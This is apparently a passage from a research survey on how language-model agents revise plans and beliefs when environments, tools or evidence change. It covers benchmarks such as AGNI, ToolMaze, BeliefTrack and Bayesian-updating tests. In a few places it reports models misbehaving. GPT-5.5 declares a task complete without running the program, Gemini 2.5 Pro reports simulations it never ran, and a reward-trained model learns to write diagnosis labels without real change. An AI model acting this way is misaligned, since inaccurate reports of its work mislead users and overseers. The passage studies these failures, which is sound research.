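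The two models therefore failed at different points. Grok often recognised that something was wrong but didn't get past it. GPT-5.5 lost only about three points between recognising a change and revising its plan, so most of its failures seem to have come earlier. One task was to build a web service in an environment where a hidden setting overrode the database configuration. In one attempt, GPT-5.5's program built without errors but couldn't start. GPT-5.5 checked that the finished file existed and declared the task complete without launching it. In another attempt, it launched the program, read the error, fixed the connection and passed all ten tests.

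Grok ran without reasoning and GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort, so the difference between their results may partly reflect those settings. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without it and had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals (15.1 points). More reasoning helped some models but not others. Going from low to high effort cut GPT-5.4-mini's gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points, while Kimi's rose slightly, from 17.4 to 21.0.

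The models differed more clearly in how often they repeated an approach that had just failed. Grok did this at least once in 40.7% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one repeat, Grok's next step was another repeat 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Diagnosing the cause of an obstacle also seems to matter. Grok completed the task 64% of the time when it revised its plan after a diagnosis, but only 20% of the time when it got past the obstacle without one, perhaps because the same cause came up again later in the task.

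The success rates come from fixed test scripts, but GPT-5.5 judged the steps. It graded its own attempts along with the others and could see whether each attempt had passed. It was instructed not to treat a pass as evidence of a diagnosis, but the result may still have influenced its labels. Bias in the labels alone is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Grok, but it could explain differences of a few points.

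### Wrong results without an error message

When a booking tool returns "Error 417", the agent can tell that something failed. If the tool returns a fare of −£12 in the usual format, the agent has to spot the mistake itself. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of fault, error messages and well-formed results with wrong content, using ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Either kind can affect a single call, so that trying again works, or persist, so that the agent needs another tool. If a fault persists and the task has no alternative tool, the right response is to stop.

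The models did far worse with these faults than with AGNI's changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks without faults and 22% with them, while GPT-5.5 went from 70% to 31%. Zhu and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned of possible tool failures and described ways to recover, which raised the completion rate to 42% for Claude and 44% for GPT-5.5. By the formula above, the warning recovered about a third of the lost successes for both models. That is less than half the share that AGNI's announcements recovered, as one would expect from a warning that doesn't identify the faulty tool or the fault.

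Zhu and colleagues separately measured how often an agent that had run into a fault responded to it correctly, whether or not it finished the task. With the warning in the prompt, the averages across nine models were roughly as follows:

| | Error message | Wrong result, no message |
|---|---|---|
| Fault affects one call | 81% | 28% |
| Fault lasts | 38% | 18% |

When a fault is temporary and produces an error message, the agent only has to try again, and most agents did. When the fault lasts, trying again is a mistake, one that Grok kept making in AGNI. When a fault produces a wrong result without an error message, trying again would still work if the fault affects only one call, but the agent first needs a reason to doubt the result.

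Some of AGNI's changes are silent too. In one task, the agent has to count the log file lines that contain certain words. AGNI changed the files' encoding, so ordinary searches found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 noted that counts of zero looked suspicious, but it searched again in the same way and reported the zeros. In another, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, found the new encoding and counted correctly.

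Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, one with ten times as many weights completed about 18 percentage points more of the fault-free tasks but recovered from only about 5 points more of the faults. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery is a separate ability that scaling does little to improve. Six models are weak evidence of a trend, since they come from several developers and differ in much besides size. But the conclusion fits GPT-5.4-mini's results in AGNI, where the model scored well on the original tasks and still had a large gap.

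### When the agent learns exactly what is wrong

If diagnosis were the only difficulty, agents should do well when told which assumption was false. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this with 307 household tasks. For example, an agent that has to get the wrinkles out of a suit might propose using an iron and learn that there is none in the home, then propose another method and learn that the user is worried about very hot tools. Each task has about 40 such hidden constraints on average at medium difficulty, the level used for the main results. The agent learns about a constraint only when its plan violates it, but the feedback then states the constraint outright. Nothing in the home changes during the task.

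GPT-5, the best of the ten models, succeeded on 67.75% of tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 34.5%. Models sometimes broke already known constraints, and about 18% of tasks ended early because an agent kept doing this without making progress. To test whether the models were losing track of the constraints, Liu and colleagues gave four of them a full list of the known constraints at every turn. The share of plans that met every constraint rose, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, but overall success rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models.

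The reason is that a plan also has to be good. Three model judges rate its safety, physical plausibility and whether it would achieve the goal, among other things, and a plan fails if its average on any of these is low. Gemini 3.1 Pro met all the constraints on 91% of tasks, so most of its failures were plans that broke no rule but wouldn't have worked well. It may be hard to think of a good way to smooth a suit when the iron and much else are ruled out. AdaPlanBench is therefore better evidence of how well models invent solutions under many restrictions than of how well they give up a false assumption. It does suggest why announcing the change in AGNI didn't close the whole gap, because an agent that knows what is wrong still has to find something that works.

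### Changes partway through a task

In AGNI, the directory is already read-only when the agent starts. This contradicts what the model learned in training, but the context contains no examples of the agent writing to the directory successfully. A tool that works ten times and then stops is a different test, because the context then contains ten examples of the old behaviour.

Psychologists study this with reversal learning, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options and the better one switches without notice. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, gave this kind of task to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The model chooses between two planets, E and V, 250 times, and each choice wins or loses 100 coins. At first E wins 80% of the time and V 20%. Later the chances may reverse,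 or become equal for a while. The prompt warns that the better planet may change several times but doesn't say when. The model sees the full record of its choices and results.

After a win, all three models nearly always chose the same planet again. After a loss, in the version with an unpredictable order of changes, GPT-5.2 and Gemini switched 21% of the time and DeepSeek 4%. People in an earlier experiment switched about half the time. Staying after one loss isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since even the better planet loses one time in five. Suppose a player is 90% sure that she is on the better planet and that one planet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. After one loss, she should still be

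$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 69\%$$

sure. After a second loss in a row this falls to 36%, and she should switch. The total winnings support this caution about the switching rates. Gemini won 136 times out of 250 and GPT-5.2 131 times, against 137 for the people.

The choices just after a reversal are better evidence of rigidity. Over the next ten choices, Gemini moved steadily towards the planet that had become better, GPT-5.2 did so more slowly, and DeepSeek hardly did at all. Wang and colleagues also counted how long each player stuck to the old planet after a reversal. When the order was unpredictable, DeepSeek averaged 27 choices, compared with 10 or 11 for the other two models and about 3 for people. A phase lasts at most 16 choices, so DeepSeek must sometimes have stuck to the old planet into later phases, when it may have been the better one again.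 The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write down what a run of losses might mean.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a harder version of the problem. In each task, the agent handles a series of cases, for example in cybersecurity or healthcare, and chooses one of four responses to each, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines the best response based on a few of the facts in the case. The agent can test the rule as often as it likes on cases it makes up. Partway through the task, the rule changes. One of the facts that mattered is replaced by another, and a further fact starts to count in the opposite direction. The agent isn't told about the change, but it sees its results get worse.

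On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 overall, GPT-6 Sol 62 and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 35. Six of the eight models had learned enough for the change to lower their scores, and they lost 27 points on average in the first batch of cases after it. All six partly recovered, but near the end they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

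The researchers also asked the agents to state the rule shortly before the change and again at the end. The two answers were identical in 36% of the episodes they could compare, and in 66% for GPT-6 Luna. Agents were better at noticing that a new fact mattered than that a familiar one now had the opposite effect. An agent that has already worked out what a fact does has little reason to test it again, but agents that repeated their old tests tended to identify the change better. Making the agents run more tests didn't raise their scores. When the researchers left all past cases and choices in the context, most models improved, but Qwen3.8-27B got worse. It had also reduced its own testing more than any other model, so it may have relied on cases from before the change.

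The usual setup removes past cases and choices from the context, leaving only the agent's own tests and the scores it received. This makes it harder to notice a change, much as the Standard harness did in ARC-AGI-3. When the researchers repeated the experiment without any rule change, the average score rose by 6 points, but GPT-6 Sol's barely moved, which is hard to explain because it too had lost accuracy when the rule changed. Still, all six models dropped sharply at the change, which is good evidence that unannounced changes still cause trouble for some recent models. The larger GPT-6 Astra was not tested.

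### Training on altered surroundings

Agents might adapt badly because they rarely had to adapt in training. Singh and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They first trained it on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. They tried ECHO too, which also trains the model to predict the terminal's output. They then repeated the GRPO training with AGNI's altered tasks making up half of the 8,000. In one version, none of the altered tasks was based on an ordinary task in the set. In the other, each task appeared in both its original and altered forms.

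| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| Half altered, different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Half altered, same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Ordinary GRPO training widened the gap between success on the original tasks and success on the altered ones, but it doesn't seem to have made the model more rigid. The last column divides success on the altered tasks by success on the original ones, and this ratio was a fifth both before and after training. The gap grew because success on both sets of tasks rose in about the same proportion. The ratio was higher with ECHO, perhaps because a model that predicts the terminal's output learns more about how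 the terminal behaves.

When training included altered tasks, the gap returned to roughly its original size, but the model succeeded much more often and kept about half of that success when the environment changed. It is less clear how far this ability extends, because the same program, AGNI, made the changes for both training and testing, and the model may have learned which kinds of trick AGNI tends to produce. On altered tasks from TB-Lite, which was not used in training, success rose only from 2.7% to 5.0% at best.

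The researchers then required the model to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels on the paired tasks raised success on the altered tasks from 29.5% to 37.9%, with no reward for the labels themselves. Another version gave the model extra reward for trying a new fix after a failure if it had labelled a step in between as diagnosing or revising. The share of failures soon followed by such a label rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the share of commands that failed more than doubled, and success on the altered tasks fell to 25.1%.

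## What counts as changing position, as opposed to writing a different reply

When Singh and colleagues trained a small model with an extra reward, it learned to write the words that go with a change of course, but not to change course usefully. The same problem occurs in conversations, where the words may be all that the user sees.

Suppose the user has explained that she lives in Leeds. The model replies "You're right, I was wrong to assume London" and then calls the booking tool with London King's Cross as the departure station. The apology and the tool call come from the same weights and almost the same context, but nothing guarantees that they will be consistent. An apology is likely after almost any correction, and a tool call for London can also be likely if the context still contains two London trains and a partial plan that uses them.

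A model's position on a question is what it tends to say and do when the question is asked in different ways. A revision is a change of position that is caused by new information and extends to the answers and actions that depend on that position. Writing "I was wrong" can therefore be evidence of a revision, but it isn't enough to count as one.

### Four tests of a revision

A real revision depends on the content of the new information. One could test this by rerunning the conversation with a different message in place of the one about Leeds. If the user writes that she lives next to King's Cross, the model should keep London. If she writes only "Are you sure?", she has given no information about where she lives. A model that apologises and drops London in all three conversations is reacting to being challenged. *BeliefShift* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for agents that talk to the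 same user over many sessions, similarly distinguishes rational revision, in which outside evidence causes the new belief, from sycophantic drift, in which a bias of the model changes the belief without new information.

To change its position, a model also has to change whatever depends on it. Leaving from Leeds changes the trains, the fares and the journey time, but not the £90 limit. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) describes an early way to measure this. The researchers used an optimiser to reverse a model's answer to one statement, checked which of its other answers changed as a result, and repeated this for thousands of statements. They then measured how often changing A also changed C when changing A changed B and changing B changed C. On their data, this would always happen in a logically consistent model. Their method edits the model itself, whereas a user can only add to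 the context, but in both cases we can ask whether the answers that depend on the change also change.

A model that has changed position may still get the consequences wrong because it is bad at the task. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that a model's ability to solve the task confounds consistency tests that rely on correct answers. In the errand example, one would first check that the model can find the right train when the user mentions Leeds from the start.

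The new position should last when the user rewords the question or the conversation moves on. If the model answers "Leeds" when she asks where she lives, she could check by asking five turns later which station she should be at on Friday. Repeating the same question is a weak test, because *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can give the same answer to a factual question every time and still quickly stop giving it when the context contains mild interference. The later question works as a test only within the same conversation, since a new conversation starts without the message about Leeds.

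Finally, a revision should show in the model's actions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures actions separately from words, comparing both a model's stated answers and its tool calls before and after text has built up in its context. It counts any change as a shift, even if the new text contains no reason for it, so a shift in this sense is broader than a revision.

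The model that apologised and booked from London fails the tests of action and consequences. It may well pass the test of content, if it would not have apologised to someone who lived next to King's Cross, and it might go on saying "Leeds" for the rest of the chat. It is most accurate to say that the model changed what it said about the departure city but not how it handled the booking.

An agent can also change its behaviour without changing what it says. Suppose the instructions state that the booking tool accepts station names. After three requests with names fail and one with a code succeeds, the agent uses codes. When the user asks how the tool identifies stations, the agent still answers that it goes by name, as the instructions state. Its behaviour depended on the new evidence and will get the user a ticket, but anyone who relies on its explanation, including another agent that receives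 a written summary, will start with the wrong method. The change in behaviour may also be limited, because the agent may only be copying the form of the last successful request. Testing it on a station that hasn't come up yet would show whether it looks up the code.

### Whether a model has beliefs to revise

The tests don't settle whether a model has beliefs that its replies express. One objection is that a model only computes likely continuations. On this view, it wrote "London" and later "Leeds" because each was likely at the time, and it believed neither. Another objection is that models are too inconsistent for talk of beliefs to be useful. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, cite experiments in which models chose differently when the same problem was framed differently, acted against their stated beliefs, or gave probabilities that broke the rules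 of probability.

The functional reply identifies a belief by its role in behavior. Smolin and Wilder quote a version of this view from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, a model can have beliefs even though its mechanism computes tokens, just as people can have beliefs even though their brains consist of neurons. Inconsistency doesn't rule out beliefs either, since people are also swayed by framing and break the rules of probability, and we still predict their actions fairly well by asking what they believe.

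The charge of inconsistency can be tested against the functional view. If a model's replies depend mostly on how each question is worded, its answers to some questions about a case should be of little help in predicting its answers to others, whereas if something like a single belief underlies them, one number should predict them all. The objection about likely continuations doesn't lead to a prediction like this, so experiments can't settle it, and Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. But to decide whether a model has revised its position, it is enough to know whether its statements and actions change together.

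Smolin and Wilder tested the prediction on three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked the model 16 questions about each case, each asked separately. Three questions asked how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, often the same one framed differently. For example, they might ask the model to recommend a kidney test if the probability of disease is above one third. They might also ask whether it would recommend the test if missing a case is twice as bad as testing needlessly, or whether it would accept a bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. If the probability of disease is $p$, the bet gains $2p-(1-p)$ points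 on average, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above one third, so all three framings call for the same choice.

The researchers then inferred one number $z$ between 0 and 1 for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and required every decision to depend on it in a simple way:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can differ between questions but not between cases, so a higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because a single number could encode any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough.

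Inferring $z$ from the probability questions and using it to predict the decisions, or the reverse, ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time for the strongest models, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much harder to predict, and they often acted only at a higher probability when the question was about a bet. These framing effects largely disappeared for the strongest models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra. In these tasks, a strong model's stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined, so it is a good guide to what the model will do.

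All of this concerns one-off decisions, and the main experiment never gave a model new evidence about a case. A smaller experiment with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, came closer to doing so. The researchers had each model write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked it repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded the question. A model's position therefore depends on the context, and the model's own earlier text can change it.

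### When statements and behaviour come apart

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether different routes to a belief lead to the same words and the same behaviour. The model learns how often a coin lands heads from a list of tosses, a count of heads and tails, or a source that states the probability, among other routes. The researchers then measure the continuation, which is the probability the model gives to heads as the next outcome in the sequence, and the estimate, which is its answer when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. A consistent reasoner would base both on the same belief.

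In the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate and the continuation responded to different kinds of evidence, with almost no overlap. Li and colleagues scored how far each output followed the proportion of heads that the model had seen or read about, from 0 for no response to 1 for following it fully. When a source stated the probability, the estimate scored 0.5 or more and the continuation 0.01. After a list of 64 tosses, the continuation scored 0.74 and the estimate 0.02. The stated probability thus changed what the model said but barely changed what it did, as with the apology before the London booking. The list had the opposite effect, as with the agent that uses codes but says the tool goes by name.

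The split was smaller in larger models. Qwen3.8-27B's estimates followed the list at 0.97, and its continuations also responded to a stated probability. A user of a current flagship model is therefore less likely to see results as extreme as Llama's. The comparison with the train errand is also loose, since continuing a sequence of tosses is a very minor action.

Li and colleagues distinguish three notions of a model's internal state. The report notion defines the state as the model's description of it. The functional notion defines it as what the model does next and how it responds to further evidence. The access notion concerns whether the model can predict its own revisions better than an observer who sees only the text. Li and colleagues leave open whether models have this ability, although users rely on it whenever they accept "I'll keep that in mind" as a forecast of what the model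 will do.

Even when two replies agree, one may be easier to overturn. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty heads in forty should both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, if they began with no opinion about the coin. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the right probability for such a person is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If the next toss lands heads, the first person should move to 3/5, or 60%, and the second only to 22/43, or about 51%. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of a belief, and they define its weight as the number of new observations it counts for. They measured weight by showing the models sixteen more tosses and seeing how far the estimates moved.

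A model that has seen 64 tosses should give them the weight of 64 tosses when it sees new ones. Nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave them the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they were shown as a list and 9 to 151 when they were shown as a summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of these models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses to them, and the weight was then 58 to 67 for both forms. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64 with both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list. When a program replaces a long conversation with a summary, the model may therefore give the same answer but be too slow or too quick to change it when new evidence comes in.

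Li and colleagues also changed some models' answers by altering the numbers the network computes while it reads. In the two smallest models, the new answer survived a short passage about a town library but mostly disappeared after sixteen tosses. At most 12% of it remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of a belief based on an ordinary list. Changing the subject is therefore a weak test of whether a revision lasts. A better test is to add a little contrary evidence and see whether the model gives up too much.

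In strategic games, researchers can compare the information in a model's internal numbers, the estimate it states and the move it makes. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games: a repeated two-player game, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players have to find out who among them doesn't know a secret word. They trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to read hidden facts such as an opponent's strategy from a model's internal numbers just before it moved. They also asked the model for the same facts in words. The probes' estimates were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons.

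The researchers then compared how much the estimates changed after each move with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Early on, the internal estimates tracked the evidence much better than the stated ones, but both got worse as the games went on. The match between the internal estimates' updates and the correct ones fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of the other two. In Llama, the early updates in the repeated game were about the right size, but later ones were too small. Updating too little would leave an old position in place even though the model's internal numbers contain the information against it.

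The models were also poor at using their estimates to choose moves. In the repeated game, each model would have earned more in about 95% of games by playing the best response to the estimate that the probe read from it. The models also played less well than their own stated estimates would have allowed. One reason is that the actions were labelled A and B, and the models preferred the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best.

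A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the internal numbers towards a different estimate of the opponent in the repeated game, the models' play shifted in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. So the estimate has some influence on the move, but other factors may matter too. The researchers use "belief" as game theorists do and don't claim that it matches the philosophical sense. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't work out a best response in writing. The gap between stated estimates and play was narrower in newer proprietary models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions but reopened with three. The narrowing fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that statements and decisions agree better in stronger models, but the three-action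 result suggests that they can still disagree when the decision is harder.

### Keeping a position when nothing relevant has changed

A model that changed its answer after every message would never miss a necessary revision, but its positions would be worthless. Logicians' theories of belief revision therefore limit when a belief should be given up. *AGM-Bench* tests models against six postulates of one such theory, AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Under the preservation postulate, one gives up no beliefs when the new information is compatible with everything one already believes. Under the success postulate, one always accepts the new information. Success makes sense if the information is known to be true, but a chat model can't assume that about every message from a user.

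*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests updating and preserving together in a benchmark called BeliefTrack. The model gets a fixed list of possible answers and, after each message, has to say which of them the evidence still allows. A program computes the correct set, so nobody has to judge whether a revision was reasonable. The two tasks are finding a rule about triples of numbers and finding a fault in an electric circuit from instrument readings.

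Suppose a model has two candidate rules, "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10", and reads that the triple 3, 8, 1 fits the hidden rule. The numbers don't ascend and their sum is 12, so only the second rule remains. If the model next reads that 9, 6, 2 also fits, it should keep its answer, because both triples rule out the same candidate. Dropping the second rule or bringing back the first would be what Xu and colleagues call a Failed Stay. If the next message instead corrects the first one and says that 3, 8, 1 does not fit, the second rule is out and the first is possible again. A model that doesn't switch commits a Failed Update. Switching is harder than crossing out one more candidate, because the model has to restore a rule it had already excluded. A message might also add that an expert feels sure about the wrong rule. BeliefTrack doesn't count this as evidence, and a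 model that answers correctly without the remark but wrongly with it commits a Failed Isolation.

The table shows the percentage of test cases in which Qwen3.5-9B, the better of the two models in the main experiment, failed in each way.

| | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: ignore noise | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: ignore noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47 | 60 | 84 | 43 | 63 | 95 |
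| With instructions for tracking evidence | 49 | 69 | 81 | 47 | 64 | 81 |
| Trained on rules | 6 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 35 |
| Trained on circuits | 31 | 34 | 42 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The original model often failed to update, but it also changed correct answers when it had no reason to. A case counts as failed if the model makes the mistake in any of several runs, so these rates are higher than those for single attempts. With three runs, for example, a 20% chance of a mistake in each would give a failure rate of 49%. Qwen2.5-7B, the other model, failed at least 97% of the time on every measure. Xu and colleagues also found substantial errors when they tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus on 135 rule problems with added noise, but the detailed results come from two small models.

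Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved when given clear instructions to keep a current list of valid evidence, ignore irrelevant remarks, recheck every candidate and restore excluded ones after a correction. Its updating got slightly worse, perhaps because following a procedure is itself hard for a small model.

Reinforcement learning worked much better. For each answer, the model received a reward equal to the overlap between its set of candidates $\hat{B}$ and the correct set $B$:

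$$r = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap B|}{|\hat{B} \cup B|}$$

If two candidates remain possible and the model lists those two and one more, the reward is 2/3. Rewarding only perfect answers also helped, but less. The training used rules and faults that didn't appear in the test, and the gains carried over from one task to the other. The model also became much better at ignoring noise, although the training contained none. This suggests that it had learned to work out its answer from the evidence instead of relying on whatever else was in the context. However, both tasks provide a short list of candidates and clearly marked evidence, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to an ordinary conversation.

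BeliefTrack found a similar gap between words and behaviour. Xu and colleagues asked the original model to rank all the candidates at certain points in the conversation. Sometimes it ranked a correct candidate first but left it out of its answer. Some failures therefore seem to arise when the model turns its ranking into a reply, though in many other cases the correct candidate had already fallen in the ranking. Training reduced both problems.

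Confident claims by an authority did more damage than flattery or time pressure, the other two kinds of noise the researchers added. The benchmark defines such claims as irrelevant, but in real life they are often relevant. If a user writes that a railway employee told her the tool accepts only codes, the model should probably try a code. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that a model trained to filter too much could stop responding to legitimate corrections or to a user who has changed her mind.

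## Revising a conclusion when the evidence contradicts it

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, so researchers can use it to test whether a model revises its beliefs too little or too much.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose the booking agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the tool accepts station names. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, here 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The agent then sends a request with the name "Leeds" and gets the error "invalid station". The error could have another cause, such as a brief fault, but it is six times as likely if the claim is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence $E$ is if the claim $H$ is true and if it is false:

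$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not }H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not }H)} = \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{4}{6}$$

Odds of 4 to 6 correspond to a probability of 4/10, so the agent, which started with a prior of 0.8, should end with a posterior of 0.4. It now has slightly more reason to think that the tool rejects names than that it accepts them, so it should try a code, but it shouldn't be sure.

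If the agent ended at 0.7, it would have updated too little, because odds of 7 to 3 would be right only if the error were about 1.7 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. If it ended at 0.1, it would have updated too much, because odds of 1 to 9 would be right only after two independent pieces of evidence of this strength (6 × 6 = 36, and 4/36 = 1/9). Sending the same request again and getting the same error wouldn't count as a second piece, since after the first error the agent should expect another. An agent can also go too far by ignoring its prior. If it started from even odds, as if it knew nothing about the tool, the error would take it to 1 to 6, or about 0.14.

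Evidence that is equally likely whether the conclusion is true or false has a ratio of 1 and should leave the agent's probability at 0.8. The rule doesn't supply the ratio, so a model could apply it correctly and still misjudge how much an error message reveals. Some tests therefore calculate the ratio from the model's own probabilities and check only whether the model is consistent with itself. Others specify the ratio, so that there is a correct posterior.

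### How closely models follow the rule

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested pretrained models without chat training for self-consistency. The models came from five families, and the largest had about 15 billion weights. In one example, the text is about literature and continues "My favourite author is". The researchers recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the next words, before and after adding the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They also recorded the probability it assigned to that sentence when the text had already named each author. The ratio of these last two probabilities is the model's own likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule uses to calculate the update the model should have made.

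Across 6,460 such combinations, the correlation between the required and actual updates was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the 15-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. This correlation rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906), but the Qwen model still updated in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases.

All the models also updated too little on average. On a logarithmic plot of actual against required updates, perfect updating gives a slope of 1, but Imran and colleagues list slopes from 0.30 to 0.48. In the booking example, slopes in this range would leave the agent's probability between about 0.63 and 0.70 instead of at 0.4. The researchers don't know why the slopes are low, but they suspect a connection with how improbable the evidence sentences were. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope. The low slopes are therefore only weak evidence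 that models underreact to evidence.

In a small test reported in *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), a model did revise its belief when shown mixed evidence. AutoDiscovery is a system in which a model proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them with code and follows up those whose results change its belief most. The system estimates the model's belief by asking it the same question many times. GPT-4o initially gave a probability of 0.96 to the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After the researchers showed it 25 statements in favour and 25 against, the probability fell to 0.51. AutoDiscovery's own method, which pools the answers from before and after the evidence, gave 0.74.

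It is unclear what probability the model should have given. If the 50 statements cancel out exactly, their combined likelihood ratio is 1 and the model should have stayed at 0.96, so pooling also moved too far. But someone who is 96% sure of a claim would expect most of a fair sample of facts to support it, so an even split would count against it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o ignored its prior, and suggest that training to follow instructions was the cause. The prompt may also have contributed. AutoDiscovery's standard prompt includes an instruction to judge the hypothesis "based on the available evidence from prior experiments", which could easily lead a model to leave out its prior. The test used one hypothesis and a model from 2024, so it shows that overreaction can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

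### Updating with reasoning, code and training

Current models calculate a posterior much better when they can reason first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds in which a model has to identify a protein as one of eight kinds. The prompt gives the prior, the exact statistical rules linking proteins to measurements, and the experimental results so far. The names and numbers are new in every world, so the model can't have memorized the answer.

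The researchers compared the model's probabilities $q$ with the correct ones $p$ by a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The measure is 0 when the model's probabilities match the correct posterior, and it grows fastest when the model has almost ruled out something that is still likely. In the booking example, the correct posterior for the claim is 0.4. An agent that gives the claim a probability of 0.7 scores 0.19, and one that gives it 0.1 scores 0.31, although both are off by 0.3. Filbry and colleagues chose this measure because dropping a correct hypothesis too early does more harm in research than keeping a wrong one for a while.

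Without reasoning, all five open-weight models tested strayed far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. They eventually gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. The newer models often picked the right protein but were overconfident or underconfident. With reasoning, three of the five came close to the correct posterior regardless of the number of results, and Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as well as the ideal agent. A second test, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, compared updates with the model's own likelihoods. Reasoning helped there too, and Gemma's updates were mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

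In a harder set of worlds, no formula gives the likelihoods, so the model has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint. When it couldn't run code, it reported the results of simulations it had never run. When it was given Python, it wrote a suitable simulation and came close to the correct posterior. It already understood the method, so its unsupported conclusions here came from the lack of a tool.

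Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film getting at least a certain rating. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers contradicted one another in over half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. For instance, someone who gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5 would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. When they asked about all the events in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. A prior from one chat and a posterior from another may therefore differ even if the evidence had no effect.

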